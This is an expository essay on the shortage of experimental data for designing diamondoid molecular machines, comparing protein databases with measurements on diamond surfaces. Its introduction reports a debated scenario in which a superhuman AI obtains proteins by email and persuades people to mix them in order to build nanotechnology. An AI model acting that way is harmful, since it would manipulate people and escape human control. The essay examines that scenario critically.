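# The shortage of experimental data for non-biological molecular machines

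## Molecular machines without biology, and the data needed to design them

A non-biological molecular machine is an atomically precise device that has moving or working parts and contains no proteins or nucleic acids. Chemists already make small ones, such as molecular lifts, muscles and axles, by ordinary reactions in solution, and three chemists shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. A more ambitious class would have stiff, diamond-like frameworks and would include bearings, gears, pumps and eventually whole factories, but these machines so far exist only as drawings and simulations. Could a very capable AI design one that works, using only existing knowledge?

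The question comes from the debate over AI risk. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that a superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, gives the example of an AI that emails DNA sequences to a firm, gets proteins back, persuades someone to mix them, and so obtains the first stage of its own nanotechnology. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares allow that such an AI would have to run some physical tests, but they expect these to slow it down only a little. Sceptics answer that the necessary data do not exist. The essay *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that too little is known about nanomachines for anyone to design a new, non-biological, self-replicating one that works the first time, and that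 the designer would need good laboratories, prototypes and detailed reports of how the prototypes failed.

### From adamantane to a bearing

The smallest relevant object is adamantane, C₁₀H₁₆, a molecule whose ten carbon atoms form a cage with the same arrangement as in diamond. Covalent bonds, in which two atoms share a pair of electrons, hold the cage together. Carbon normally forms four bonds, and in adamantane some of these go to hydrogen atoms where a diamond crystal would have more carbon. The carbon–carbon distance is 0.154 nanometres, almost exactly the same as in diamond. Adamantane occurs in petroleum, chemists first synthesised it in 1941, and it now costs about two dollars a gram.

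A crystal of adamantane is nevertheless soft, with a measured stiffness less than a hundredth of diamond's, because its cage-shaped molecules attract one another only weakly. A stiff machine part would need an unbroken network of covalent bonds throughout.

Chemists use "diamondoid" only for adamantane and its larger relatives. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who began the informal Nanofactory Collaboration in 2000 to work towards diamond-based manufacturing, use it much more loosely. The Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* applies it to any stiff covalent solid similar to diamond in strength or inertness, including carbon nanotubes and even sapphire. The useful definition for machine design falls between these two and covers stiff, strongly bonded structures with a diamond-like framework, whether they have 26 atoms, like adamantane, or several thousand.

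The second object is a diamond surface covered with hydrogen. Cutting a diamond crystal leaves carbon atoms on the new face with unused bonding sites, called dangling bonds. A dangling bond usually holds one unpaired electron, which makes it a kind of radical, and most radicals react readily with nearby atoms and molecules. On the crystal face labelled (100), neighbouring carbon atoms can pair up in rows, and one hydrogen atom then caps the remaining free bond of each. The capped surface is nearly inert. Removing one chosen hydrogen atom creates one reactive site in a known place, and most schemes for building on diamond begin with this step.

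The third object is a molecular bearing that nobody has made. It comes from *Nanosystems* (1992), the technical treatise in which the engineer K. Eric Drexler made the case for diamondoid machinery. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) describes the bearing, one of the simplest in Drexler's book. Its 206 atoms of carbon, silicon, oxygen and hydrogen form a small shaft inside a ring-shaped sleeve 2.2 nanometres across.

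The bearing has no lubricant and relies instead on a mismatch between the shaft, whose atomic pattern repeats six times around the circle, and the sleeve, whose pattern repeats fourteen times. The bumps on one surface can therefore never all settle into the hollows of the other at once. The energy of the pair repeats 42 times in a full turn (42 is the lowest common multiple of 6 and 14), and variations so closely spaced tend to be very small. Freitas puts the energy barrier between mismatched surfaces of this kind at around a thousandth of the thermal energy at room temperature, in which case heat alone would keep the shaft turning back and forth. As of 1998, according to Freitas, no one had extensively studied whether one part could slide into the other undamaged or whether the bearing would have to be grown as a single piece.

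### The proposal in *Nanosystems*

The first part of Drexler's book covers thermal vibration, placement errors, damage and energy loss. The second designs components and systems built from them, including bearings, gears, pumps, motors, computers that calculate with sliding rods, and mills and manipulator arms that would assemble further parts. The third proposes a route to these machines from existing technology. The route starts with building blocks that assemble themselves in solution, continues with a first generation of solution-based machines, and reaches diamondoid materials in an inert environment only at the third stage. Yudkowsky's scenario, with its proteins in a beaker, follows the same order.

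Why diamondoid at all? In Drexler's *Design of Diamondoid Nanomachines*, a conference abstract, the reasons are predictability, stability and control of position in spite of thermal vibration. A standard formula shows the force of the last one. If a spring of stiffness *k* holds a part in place at temperature *T*, the part wanders from its resting point by a typical distance

σ = √(k_B T / k),

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre keeps the wandering to about 0.02 nanometres, a small fraction of a bond length. At 0.1 newtons per metre the part strays by 0.2 nanometres, more than the distance between bonded carbon atoms, and a tool that loose could easily react with the wrong one.

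This level of accuracy matters because the parts would be made by mechanosynthesis, which makes or breaks chosen covalent bonds by mechanically positioning the reactants. In ordinary chemistry, molecules meet at random and the chemist steers the result by choosing reagents and conditions, whereas in mechanosynthesis the tool's position determines where the reaction happens. The Nanofactory Collaboration describes a cycle in which a tool approaches the workpiece, adds or removes one or a few atoms, withdraws, and is recharged for the next round, usually in an ultra-high vacuum so that stray molecules do not interfere. One such step is called a positional reaction.

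The performance Drexler calculated for the full system is far beyond any existing instrument. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) lists figures including placement of reactive molecules to about 0.1 nanometres, more than a million operations per second for each device, and a kilogram of product in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours). *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains that a population of specialised devices would jointly make all the parts of all the others, so the factory could grow without any single device copying itself. Drexler acknowledged, in words that Freitas quotes, that the ability to model such machines "has far outrun our ability to make them."

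### Energies and barriers

Most of the modelling starts from one mathematical object. For a given set of atoms, quantum mechanics assigns an energy to every possible arrangement, and the energy as a function of all the positions is the potential energy surface. The word "surface" is a courtesy. Each atom has three coordinates, so the 206-atom bearing has 618, or 612 once its overall position and orientation drop out. The slope of the surface gives the force on each atom:

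F = −∂E/∂R.

Stable structures sit in the valleys of the energy landscape. To change from one structure to another, the atoms have to cross a pass between two valleys, and the height of the lowest pass above the starting valley is the reaction barrier. Density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method, computes the energy of an arrangement of atoms from its electron density.

Barriers govern speed very steeply. A rough rule for a single reacting group is

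rate ≈ 10¹³ per second × exp(−E_b / k_B T),

with E_b the barrier. At room temperature a barrier of 1 electronvolt gives about one crossing every two hours. At 4 kelvin, where many of the most delicate experiments take place, heat would not carry the atoms over such a barrier in the lifetime of the universe, though light atoms such as hydrogen can sometimes tunnel through one. Mechanosynthesis supplies the missing energy by force. Pushing the tool down or pulling it back changes the landscape itself, and a barrier that heat could not overcome may shrink or vanish along the way. Pulling can also lower the barrier to some quite different reaction, and the designer needs to know which one gives way first.

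### Seeing and moving single atoms

Most of the laboratory work uses two instruments, both scanning probe microscopes. The scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) holds a sharp conducting tip within about a nanometre of a surface and applies a voltage. Electrons tunnel across the gap, and the current falls roughly tenfold for each 0.1 nanometre the gap widens. In the usual mode, a control circuit raises and lowers the tip as it scans to keep the current constant, and the recorded heights form the image.

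The image maps electrons within a range of energies, so a bright spot may be a raised atom or a dangling bond. Researchers often identify a structure by simulating the image a candidate structure would produce and comparing it with the measured one.

The atomic force microscope (AFM) measures the force between a tip and a surface. The most precise versions do this by detecting changes in the frequency at which a tiny spring carrying the tip vibrates. The AFM needs no current and, as Rintamaki notes, works on surfaces that do not conduct, such as pure diamond.

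Either instrument can also move atoms. In 1990 Don Eigler, a physicist at IBM, used an STM to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials on nickel at 4 kelvin. The xenon atoms rested on the metal without bonding to it covalently. To break or form covalent bonds, the operator can send a voltage pulse that knocks a hydrogen atom off a silicon surface, or bring the tip close enough for a bond to form and then pull it away. The same tip also images the surface, so a reaction that changes the last few atoms of the tip also changes the images.

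### Four kinds of data

A designer who wanted the bearing, or anything like it, would need data on structures, energies and forces, reaction outcomes, and the behaviour of finished devices. One imagined assembly step illustrates the differences between these kinds of data. The workpiece is a hydrogen-covered diamond surface with two neighbouring hydrogen atoms removed, which leaves two dangling bonds. The tool is an adamantane-like cage with a germanium atom in place of one carbon, and a pair of carbon atoms is attached to the germanium. The tool comes down over the gap, the pair bonds to the surface, and the tool pulls away, leaving the pair behind. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, carried out a closely related step on silicon.

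**Structures** are the positions of the atoms. Before the step, the designer needs to know the spacing of the two open sites, the shape of the tool, and the room between the tool and the hydrogen atoms around the gap. Afterwards, the designer needs to know whether the carbon pair lies across both sites, as intended, or stands upright on one of them with a reactive end exposed. Both arrangements contain the same atoms, but the next step would go differently on each. A well-known dispute was partly about structure. Richard Smalley, the Nobel laureate who helped discover the football-shaped carbon molecule C₆₀, objected in 2001 that a reaction site has no room for the ten or so atoms needed to control it. Drexler replied, in Rintamaki's account, that about three would be enough.

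Smalley's other objection was that atoms would stick to the manipulator. Whether they do depends on **energies and forces**. As the tool withdraws, the bond between germanium and carbon stretches together with the bonds between carbon and diamond. If the germanium bond breaks first, the carbon pair stays on the surface; otherwise the tool pulls it away, perhaps with a piece of the workpiece attached. Drexler pointed to experiments that had already placed single atoms, which show that sticking is not universal, though it could still happen with a particular tool. To determine whether it would happen with the germanium tool, the designer needs the energy of every arrangement of atoms along the intended and unwanted paths, and the forces that bend the tool as it moves.

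**Reaction outcomes** are measured by attempting a step many times and recording what happens. A useful record gives the tool, the site, the temperature and the depth of approach, then counts how often the pair ended up in place, the pair stayed on the tool, a hydrogen atom was torn from a neighbouring site, or nothing changed. It includes negative results, the attempts that missed the intended product, because successes alone would not show how far off centre the tool can be before it takes the wrong atom. The success rate also limits what can be built. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and mistakes cannot be repaired, a part that takes 100 steps comes out right with probability *p*¹⁰⁰, which is 37% when *p* is 99% and 90% when *p* is 99.9%.

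The imagined step would provide no data on how finished devices behave, because two carbon atoms on a surface have no moving parts. Researchers would have to complete many steps to make a shaft and a sleeve before they could measure how hard the shaft is to turn, how much heat it gives off, whether the two parts bond to each other under load, and how long the bearing lasts.

For now, researchers use simulations in place of these measurements. Freitas reports that William Goddard's group at the California Institute of Technology simulated a planetary gear with 3,557 atoms, which ran as intended below a billion turns per second and became unstable near a hundred billion. With Drexler's help, the software developer Will Ware animated a simulation of a bearing from page 298 of *Nanosystems*, in which the shaft turned once every 200 picoseconds. The Foresight Institute's *How a molecular nanotechnology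 bearing will actually move* called it the most accurate simulation of a molecular bearing to date. In an update to *Molecular dynamics simulation of small bearing design* (2006), Ware reported that the temperature in the simulation was wrong. Closer analysis had revealed the mistake, since there was no real bearing to check the simulation against.

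## What the protein and gene databases contain, and why a model can learn from them

Researchers who simulate a protein can often check the result against a measured structure in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a free public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins, DNA and RNA. Ware could not check the bearing this way. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and its PDB entry gives the positions of the atoms in that shape and the measurements used to determine them.

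### The Protein Data Bank

The archive opened in 1971 with seven structures. It held 250,441 on 5 March 2026, according to wwPDB (2026), the international partnership that runs it, and more than 260,000 by September (Chithari, Young and colleagues, 2026, *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk*). Laboratories deposited a record 20,974 structures in 2025, according to RCSB PDB, the archive's American data centre (*Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*). About 53% of these came from X-ray crystallography, which works out atomic positions from the way a crystal scatters X-rays, and 45% from electron microscopy. About 60,000 structural biologists have contributed since the archive began (Biester, Zardecki and colleagues, 2026, *RCSB PDB web portal RCSB.org for biotechnology research*).

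The archive covers far fewer than 250,000 different proteins, because researchers study the same ones repeatedly, often with a different drug attached. Berman and Burley's *Protein Data Bank (PDB)* reports more than 700 structures of a single HIV enzyme and more than 4,600 of proteins from the virus that causes COVID-19.

Depositing a structure was voluntary at first. The International Union of Crystallography published guidelines in 1989, and most journals came to require a PDB entry before they would publish a structure. Since 2008 crystallographers have also had to submit their diffraction data, and similar rules for the other main methods followed in 2010 and 2016. Software can therefore check the proposed atoms against the measurements, as well as checking that the bond lengths and angles make chemical sense. It produces a validation report for every new structure, which the depositor,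 the journal's reviewers and later users can read. A worldwide staff of about 20 specialist curators then checks each entry by hand, for instance by comparing its amino acid sequence with the sequence databases. Users can see how well the data support a structure, although these checks don't guarantee that it is right.

Reproducing the structures in the Protein Data Bank would cost more than $23 billion, according to the current official estimate in RCSB PDB's *Enabling Breakthroughs in Scientific and Biomedical Research and Education*. That is $100,000 for each of about 230,000 structures, the same cost per structure that the centre assumed when it calculated an earlier total, as RCSB PDB's *Impact* shows. On this assumption, the 250,441 structures of March 2026 would cost about $25 billion. The figure is best read as an order of magnitude. Berman and Burley put the cost of checking and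 archiving a new structure at about $420, so nearly all of the money goes on the experiments.

### Gene sequences as experimental results

The sequence databases are much larger, because reading DNA is cheap and a protein's amino acid sequence can be worked out directly from its gene using the genetic code. UniProt, the main catalogue of proteins, had 203,130,941 entries in its central Knowledgebase in January 2026, and its sequence archive had about 1.05 billion (UniProt, 2026). The Knowledgebase used to be larger, but in 2025 UniProt's staff began removing redundant material in stages. *A novel method to select Reference Proteomes in UniProt* (Raposo, Martinez Marin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 43% reduction from the third release of 2025, achieved mainly by keeping one or a few representative sets of proteins for each species. *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of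 the dark proteome* (Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder, 2026) puts the number of entries due to remain at about 141 million. The sequences of the removed entries stay in the archive.

Metagenomic collections add proteins from organisms that nobody has grown in a laboratory. Researchers take DNA straight from soil, seawater or the gut, and software finds the genes in it. MGnify (2026), one of the largest such collections, listed about 1.66 billion different protein sequences in July 2026. EMBL-EBI's *New MGnify Proteins web resources launched* gives a higher figure, 2.5 billion, for the mid-2024 release. Buchfink, Barbé and colleagues combined 19 billion sequences from many sources in *Clustering the protein universe of life using DIAMOND DeepClust*. The collections overlap, so adding their sizes would count some sequences more than once.

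Researchers have studied few of these proteins directly. Even in Swiss-Prot, the part of UniProt that experts review by hand, only 21.2% of the 576,073 entries have direct evidence that the protein exists, according to Expasy's *UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot protein knowledgebase release 2026_04 statistics* (2026). For another two-thirds, experts inferred the protein's existence from similar proteins, so calling the sequences experimental data may seem odd.

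The experiments took place in living organisms. Copying errors constantly change genes, and some of these changes alter the proteins that the genes encode. If a change stops an essential protein from folding or working, the organism leaves few or no descendants, and the changed sequence disappears. The surviving sequences encode proteins that have worked well enough in living cells, usually for a very long time.

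Evolution tests an enormous number of mutations. A bacterium such as *E. coli* makes roughly one lasting error for every five billion letters of DNA it copies, so in a population of a trillion cells every possible single-letter change arises dozens of times in each generation. If thousands of related sequences all have the same amino acid at one position, the alternatives have almost certainly occurred and failed. A gap in a laboratory's records is much less informative, since it may only mean that nobody ran the experiment.

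This evidence has limits. Natural selection favors whatever helps an organism survive and reproduce, so an amino acid may stay the same because it helps with a chemical reaction rather than because the fold needs it. Close relatives also inherit the same sequence, so they repeat a single result many times. UniProt's January release contained 475 million distinct sequences or fragments, but only 60 million groups when those sharing at least about half their amino acids were counted together.

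### A worked example of coevolution

Sequences can also show which parts of a chain touch once it has folded. A biologist can line up versions of the same protein from different species so that corresponding positions fall in the same column. Three columns from an invented alignment of eight species illustrate the idea. K stands for lysine, which is positively charged, and E for glutamate, which is negatively charged. L and I are two similar amino acids with no charge.

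| Species | Position 12 | Position 30 | Position 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | L | E |
| 2 | K | I | E |
| 3 | K | L | E |
| 4 | K | I | E |
| 5 | E | L | K |
| 6 | E | I | K |
| 7 | E | L | K |
| 8 | E | I | K |

Position 57 has an E wherever position 12 has a K, and a K wherever position 12 has an E. The two positions probably sit side by side in the folded protein, where the opposite charges of K and E attract. A mutation from K to E at position 12 would put two negative charges next to each other and weaken the fold, and a mutation from E to K at position 57 would repair the damage. Organisms with only one of the two changes would do worse, and none appears in the table. The positions are 45 places apart along the chain, so the chain must bend back on itself to bring them together.

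Mutual information, a standard measure of how much one column reveals about another, puts a number on the pattern:

MI = Σ p(a,b) × log₂[ p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b)) ].

Here p(a) is the share of sequences with amino acid *a* in the first column, p(b) is the share with *b* in the second, and p(a,b) is the share with both. Positions 12 and 57 show only two combinations, each in half of the sequences, which gives

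MI = 2 × ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit.

All four possible combinations occur equally often at positions 12 and 30, so each logarithm is log₂(¼ ÷ ¼) = 0. Knowing one column therefore doesn't help predict the other.

Eight sequences would be far too few in practice. There are 35 ways to divide eight species into two groups of four, so an unrelated column with the same even split would have a 1 in 35 chance of matching position 12. A protein of 200 amino acids has 19,900 pairs of positions. If every column divided evenly, about 570 pairs would match perfectly by chance, enough to hide the real contacts. Thousands of sequences remove most of these accidental matches, but only if the sequences are reasonably independent. If species 1 to 4 all inherited their K and E from one ancestor, their four rows record only one event. Positions can also be linked indirectly. When A touches B and B touches C, A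 and C may vary together without touching, and a good statistical method has to separate such pairs from real contacts.

With enough reliable contacts, a program can work out the protein's fold, much as knowing which towns are neighbours limits how a map can look. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) traces modern structure prediction to research of this kind, from Charles Yanofsky's 1964 mutation experiments to Debora Marks and colleagues' 2011 computation of protein structures from sequence variation.

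Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its program for predicting a protein's structure from its sequence, on structures from the PDB. To make a prediction, AlphaFold also uses an alignment of related sequences from collections such as UniProt and MGnify. Liang and Zardecki (2025), in *RCSB Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, write that the protein prediction and design work behind the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry "depended critically" on open access to the archive's structures. They work for the archive and have an interest in that conclusion, but AlphaFold's training supports it.

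The data were not enough by themselves. The PDB already held 100,000 structures in 2014, but predictions did not become accurate enough for wide use until AlphaFold 2 appeared in 2020. That advance also required better learning methods and more computing power. An AI with better methods than AlphaFold's might need less data, although the history of protein prediction does not show how much less.

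### Standard parts, standard files and blind tests

Proteins also share one chemistry, since cells build them from twenty standard amino acids joined by the same kind of bond. This is true of both the average protein in Swiss-Prot, which has 363 amino acids, and the longest, a mouse muscle protein called titin, which has 35,213. A model can therefore apply what it learns about one protein to others. Even if each PDB entry contained only 300 amino acids, 250,000 entries would provide 75 million amino acids, or nearly four million examples of each of the twenty kinds on average. The shared chemistry also helps experimenters, who can put the gene for almost any protein into bacteria and often collect the protein in quantity.

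Machine parts made of stiff covalent solids are not built from a small set of standard units, as proteins and genes are. Most atoms inside a diamond-like part are carbon with four single bonds, but there is more variety at surfaces, in strained rings and at the tips of tools, where a designer most needs to know what will happen. A measurement on one tool may be of little use in predicting how a tool with a different atom at its tip will behave.

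A common file format makes the protein data easy to combine. The PDB's 1976 format was based on the 80-column punch card and had so little room that curators had to split large structures, such as ribosomes, across several files. Its replacement, PDBx/mmCIF, became the archive's master format in 2014 and compulsory for crystallographers' deposits in 2019 (Feng, Balasubramaniyan and colleagues, *Protein Data Bank (PDB) Archive*, 2026). A shared dictionary defines each quantity and how it relates to the others, so one program can read the whole archive and detect many inconsistencies automatically, and someone training a model does not have to decode the separate conventions of thousands of laboratories.

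The field also has a test that is hard to cheat. Every two years, the organisers of CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, give competitors the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, and assessors compare the competitors' predictions with the experimental structures. A large model can reproduce answers from its training data, so success with old structures may only reflect memorisation. Laboratories have provided 1,300 targets over sixteen rounds, according to RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management* (2026). The supply of unpublished structures is large, since depositors asked the archive to withhold 85.6% of the structures deposited in 2025 until publication. A contest of the same size in mechanosynthesis would need about 80 unpublished results every two years.

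### Where prediction is weaker inside biology

If success depends on these data, predictions should be worse where the databases contain less relevant data, and biology provides several ways to check this. CASP now concentrates on problems for which deep learning is still inadequate. According to RCSB PDB, this narrower focus has made good targets harder to find.

Proteins with few known relatives are the most direct test, because their alignments contain few sequences. John Jumper and colleagues reported in their 2021 paper on AlphaFold 2 that accuracy fell substantially when the alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences. Many proteins could fall below that number. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder cite a survey of 26,931 environmental samples that found 1.17 billion protein sequences with no detectable similarity to about 102,000 reference genomes or to Pfam, a catalogue of known protein families.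 Some of these sequences do resemble one another, however. The survey found 106,198 new groups with more than 100 members each, which may be enough for a useful alignment.

The PDB also contains proteins that researchers designed on a computer. These have no evolutionary history of their own, yet prediction programs often get their structures right. A trained model must therefore have learned general rules about how chains of amino acids fold, beyond what it can get from an alignment. This is the best evidence from biology that a model can go beyond the examples nature provides. But the designed proteins have the same twenty building blocks and the same bond between them as natural proteins, and the models learned the rules from all or a large part of a quarter of a million measured structures.

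Evolutionary records help even less with small molecules that bind to proteins, including most drugs. A drug has no ancestors, so there is no alignment to show which of its atoms touch the protein. The chemistry is also far more varied. The PDB gives each type of building block and each bound molecule a code, and Feng and colleagues report that it has used up all of the roughly 46,000 three-character codes that letters and digits allow. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind published in 2024, placed the small molecule within 0.2 nanometres of its measured position in about three-quarters of 428 test cases. This is a good result without an evolutionary record of the small molecule, and it shows that measured structures can partly take the place of sequences. But about a quarter of the placements missed even this fairly generous threshold, which is longer than a carbon–carbon bond.

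Data on motion are scarcer still. Crystallography and electron microscopy account for about 98% of recent deposits, and an entry from either usually shows a molecule in one position or a few. Nuclear magnetic resonance, which Berman and Burley describe as particularly well suited to measuring protein motion, supplied 1.3% of the structures deposited in 2025. DeepMind acknowledged in its AlphaFold 3 paper that the program typically predicts static structures like those in the PDB. For example, it predicted a closed shape for E3 ubiquitin ligases, enzymes that mark other proteins for destruction, both with and without a small molecule bound. These enzymes are open when empty, and experimenters have seen them closed only with the molecule bound.

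## What has been measured on diamond surfaces and in other covalent structures

William and Lawrence Bragg used X-rays to determine how atoms are arranged in diamond in 1913, about 45 years before anyone solved the structure of a protein. But for a designer of very small parts, the surface of the crystal matters more than the interior. In the 206-atom bearing, for example, most atoms lie at or next to a surface. Diamond surfaces have proved much harder to measure than the interior.

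### Why diamond is hard to image

Most of the work concerns the (100) face, which many physicists call (001). The labels are interchangeable because a diamond crystal looks the same from both directions.

An STM needs a current, and pure diamond barely conducts. Freeing an electron in diamond takes about 5.5 electronvolts, roughly five times as much as in silicon. Carbon atoms also sit closer together than silicon atoms, so the microscope has to resolve finer details. On the bare surface, the outermost electrons spread along the rows of paired atoms, which makes individual atoms even harder to distinguish. Sung, Oberg and colleagues (2024) also report in *Identification of defects and the origins of surface noise* that diamond surfaces are hard and often rough, which makes the tip unstable, and that there are few established ways to recondition a tip inside the vacuum chamber.

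A layer of hydrogen helps because hydrogenated diamond conducts along its surface in air. The usual explanation is that a film of adsorbed water takes electrons from the diamond and leaves mobile positive charges behind (summarised in *Near surface donor-acceptor pairs in hydrogenated homoepitaxial diamond nanolayers*, Romshin, Bolshakov and colleagues, 2026). STM groups resolved the atomic structure of the hydrogenated surface in the 1990s. The bare surface took much longer, and the AFM images that eventually showed its pairs of carbon atoms did not resolve the two atoms within each pair.

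Sung and colleagues identified nine kinds of defect on the hydrogenated surface by comparing their STM images with simulated images of 25 possible defects. The simulations reproduced the bright features well but made the dark ones too deep, in one case by more than 0.1 nanometres, probably because a real tip is blunter than the simulated one. One of the nine matched its simulation so poorly that the researchers say they may have misidentified it.

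They also found that between 0.5% and 2% of the surface carbon atoms had a reactive defect before anyone tried to build on the surface. If these defects are randomly distributed, a patch of 100 surface carbon atoms would have a 13% to 61% chance of containing none.

### Individual carbon atoms

In *Atomic observation on diamond (001) surfaces with non-contact atomic force microscopy* (2024), Zhang, Yasui and colleagues published the first images of individual carbon atoms on clean diamond. They grew a diamond film, heated it in vacuum to about 1,020 °C for two hours to remove the hydrogen, and scanned it at room temperature with an AFM.

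Many AFM groups attach a carbon monoxide molecule to the tip because the molecule hardly reacts and gives sharp images of bonds. In the group's simulation, such a tip did not resolve the individual carbon atoms on diamond. The group instead used bare silicon tips, which are reactive, and brought them close enough for a chemical bond to begin forming with the atom underneath.

In the images, the two atoms of each pair appeared 0.217 ± 0.022 nanometres apart. DFT calculations give a distance of only 0.139 nanometres, the same as between neighbouring carbon atoms in benzene. The tip accounts for a little of the difference because it drags the atoms as it passes, stretching the pair by at most 0.016 nanometres. The main cause is the direction of the bond that forms between the tip and each carbon atom. The atom's free orbital leans away from the other atom in the pair, so the pull on the tip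 is strongest slightly to the outer side of the atom, and the microscope in effect maps where the pull is strongest.

A simulation of the whole scan gave an apparent length of 0.210 nanometres with a rigid tip and 0.239 with a flexible one, both within the experimental error. On the hydrogenated surface, where no bond forms, the measured spacing of the hydrogen atoms was 0.245 nanometres and the modelled spacing was 0.247. The experiment therefore supports the calculated length of 0.139 nanometres but does not measure it directly. Reading the length straight from the image would overestimate it by more than half.

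The force measurements are at least as useful to a designer. The peak attraction over the clean surface was 2.7 nanonewtons, and DFT gave 3.35, which is 24% higher. Over the hydrogenated surface, the measured peak was 0.3 nanonewtons and the calculated one 0.29. The calculation assumed an ideal silicon tip, but the exact arrangement of atoms at the end of the real tip is unknown, so errors in DFT may not explain the whole difference. Despite this uncertainty, the measurements clearly show that a silicon tip bonds to bare diamond but interacts only weakly with hydrogenated diamond.

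The same group, Zhang, Yasui and colleagues (2025), later found that extra carbon atoms on the bare surface sit in pairs, and that the pairs line up in short ribbons (*Dimer ribbon structures on diamond (001) surfaces revealed with atomic force microscopy*). *Regional chemical potential analysis for material surfaces* (2025) cites their finding that the microscope tip is attracted more strongly to the pairs at the ends of a ribbon than to those in the middle. This measures reactivity atom by atom on a surface very similar to a half-built diamond layer.

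Other elements have had much less attention. Fukuda, Marin Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Regional Chemical Potential Analysis to Si Adsorption*, describe the behaviour of silicon atoms on this face as "largely unexplored", and their own study is a calculation. The calculation suggests that silicon would line up along the rows of surface pairs, whereas the carbon ribbons run across them. Silicon is directly below carbon in the periodic table, so measurements on one element may be a poor guide even to a chemically similar one.

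Many other groups study diamond surfaces to make quantum sensors, which rely on a nitrogen atom next to a gap in the crystal a few nanometres below the surface. In *An integrated ultrahigh vacuum cluster tool for diamond surface science*, Yuan, Sangtawesin and colleagues (2026) point out that most of these experiments expose the diamond to air between preparation and measurement, so researchers can't tell how much of the noise comes from contamination and how much from the surface's own defects. The group has built a set of connected vacuum chambers in which a surface stays clean for over a month. *Atomic-scale imaging and charge state manipulation of NV centers* (2025) describes STM with a conducting sheet of graphene laid over the diamond, which reveals buried defects rather than the surface atoms a builder would need to see.

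### Growth, nanodiamonds and molecules from petroleum

Growing diamond from gas involves a very large number of successful reactions. In four hours, Zhang and colleagues grew a film about 400 nanometres thick on a crystal 3 millimetres square, adding around 6 × 10¹⁷ carbon atoms. They did not choose where any atom went or record the individual reactions.

Diamond growers control depth much better than position. Romshin and colleagues grew a wedge of diamond that thickened by only about 6 nanometres over 25 micrometres.

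In the accepted model of diamond growth, a CH₃ group from the gas attaches to the surface and turns into a CH₂ bridge between two carbon atoms, and a second CH₃ group then joins the bridge to begin a new layer. Sung and colleagues found all three stages on their surface, and the CH₂ bridge was the most common defect. They also swept the voltage on the tip and saw single hydrogen atoms leave some defects and cap others. These are reaction outcomes on diamond itself, but the yield was low, and the researchers had trouble repeating the removal, which sometimes affected a defect up to a nanometre from the tip.

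Eiichi Nakamura's team turned adamantane directly into diamond by firing an electron beam at tiny adamantane crystals in vacuum, at room temperature or colder, according to the University of Tokyo's *Making diamonds with electron radiation* (2025). Through an electron microscope, they watched the molecules lose hydrogen and fuse into defect-free diamonds up to 10 nanometres across, the largest holding about 90,000 carbon atoms. The team also reported that the other hydrocarbons they tried did not form diamond. The diamonds are roughly spherical, and the method offers no way to choose their shape.

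Diamondoid molecules from petroleum are smaller and much better defined. In 2003 Jeremy Dahl, Shenggao Liu and Robert Carlson reported isolating molecules of four to eleven fused cages and confirmed several structures by X-ray crystallography. The molecules are pieces of hydrogen-covered diamond about a nanometre across, with every atom accounted for.

In 2011, Peter Schreiner and colleagues reported linking pairs of diamondoids through carbon–carbon bonds as long as 0.170 nanometres, about a tenth longer than normal. The linked molecules broke down noticeably only above 200 °C. Based on calculations, the researchers attributed this stability to attraction between the hydrogen-covered faces of the two halves. In a bearing, two such faces would move past each other.

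### Edges, strain and sliding

No one has yet made and measured a larger diamond-like part of a chosen shape, and this leaves three obvious gaps.

The structure of diamond edges is partly known. Sung and colleagues' images include steps one atomic layer high, and an STM group published a study of steps on clean diamond in 2002. Alfonso, Drabold and Ulloa had already calculated the shape of such steps in *Structure of diamond(100) stepped surfaces from ab initio calculations* (1996). But a step on a flat crystal is rather different from the rim of a thin sleeve, where two or three faces meet within a few atoms of each other.

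Most of what is known about strain comes from small molecules. Cubane, a cube of eight carbon atoms whose bonds meet at 90° instead of the usual 109.5°, is stable at room temperature. Schreiner's stretched bonds are another example. No one has bent a strip of diamond a few atoms thick into a closed ring and checked which bonds break.

Experiments on sliding have produced better data for carbon nanotubes and graphite than for diamond. In 2000 John Cumings and Alex Zettl pulled the inner tubes of a multiwalled carbon nanotube in and out of the outer ones and saw no wear. In 2004 Martin Dienwiebel and colleagues dragged a flake of graphite over graphite and found that friction almost vanished unless the two lattices lined up. The same mismatch is supposed to let Drexler's bearing turn freely, so the principle has experimental support. But graphite and nanotube walls have no hydrogen on them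 and no unused bonds to form across the gap. Engineers have measured friction between pieces of diamond for decades, but the contacts had many rough spots of unknown structure.

### Larger records nearby

Much more has been measured on covalent structures other than diamond. The Cambridge Structural Database (CSD), which collects crystal structures of organic and metal-organic compounds, held over 1.42 million structures in September 2026, according to CCDC's *What's New?* (2026). That is more than five times as many as the Protein Data Bank. The January statistics in CCDC's *CSD Entries* (2026) list 655,284 organic structures. The whole database gives positions for 126 million atoms, an average of about 93 per entry with coordinates.

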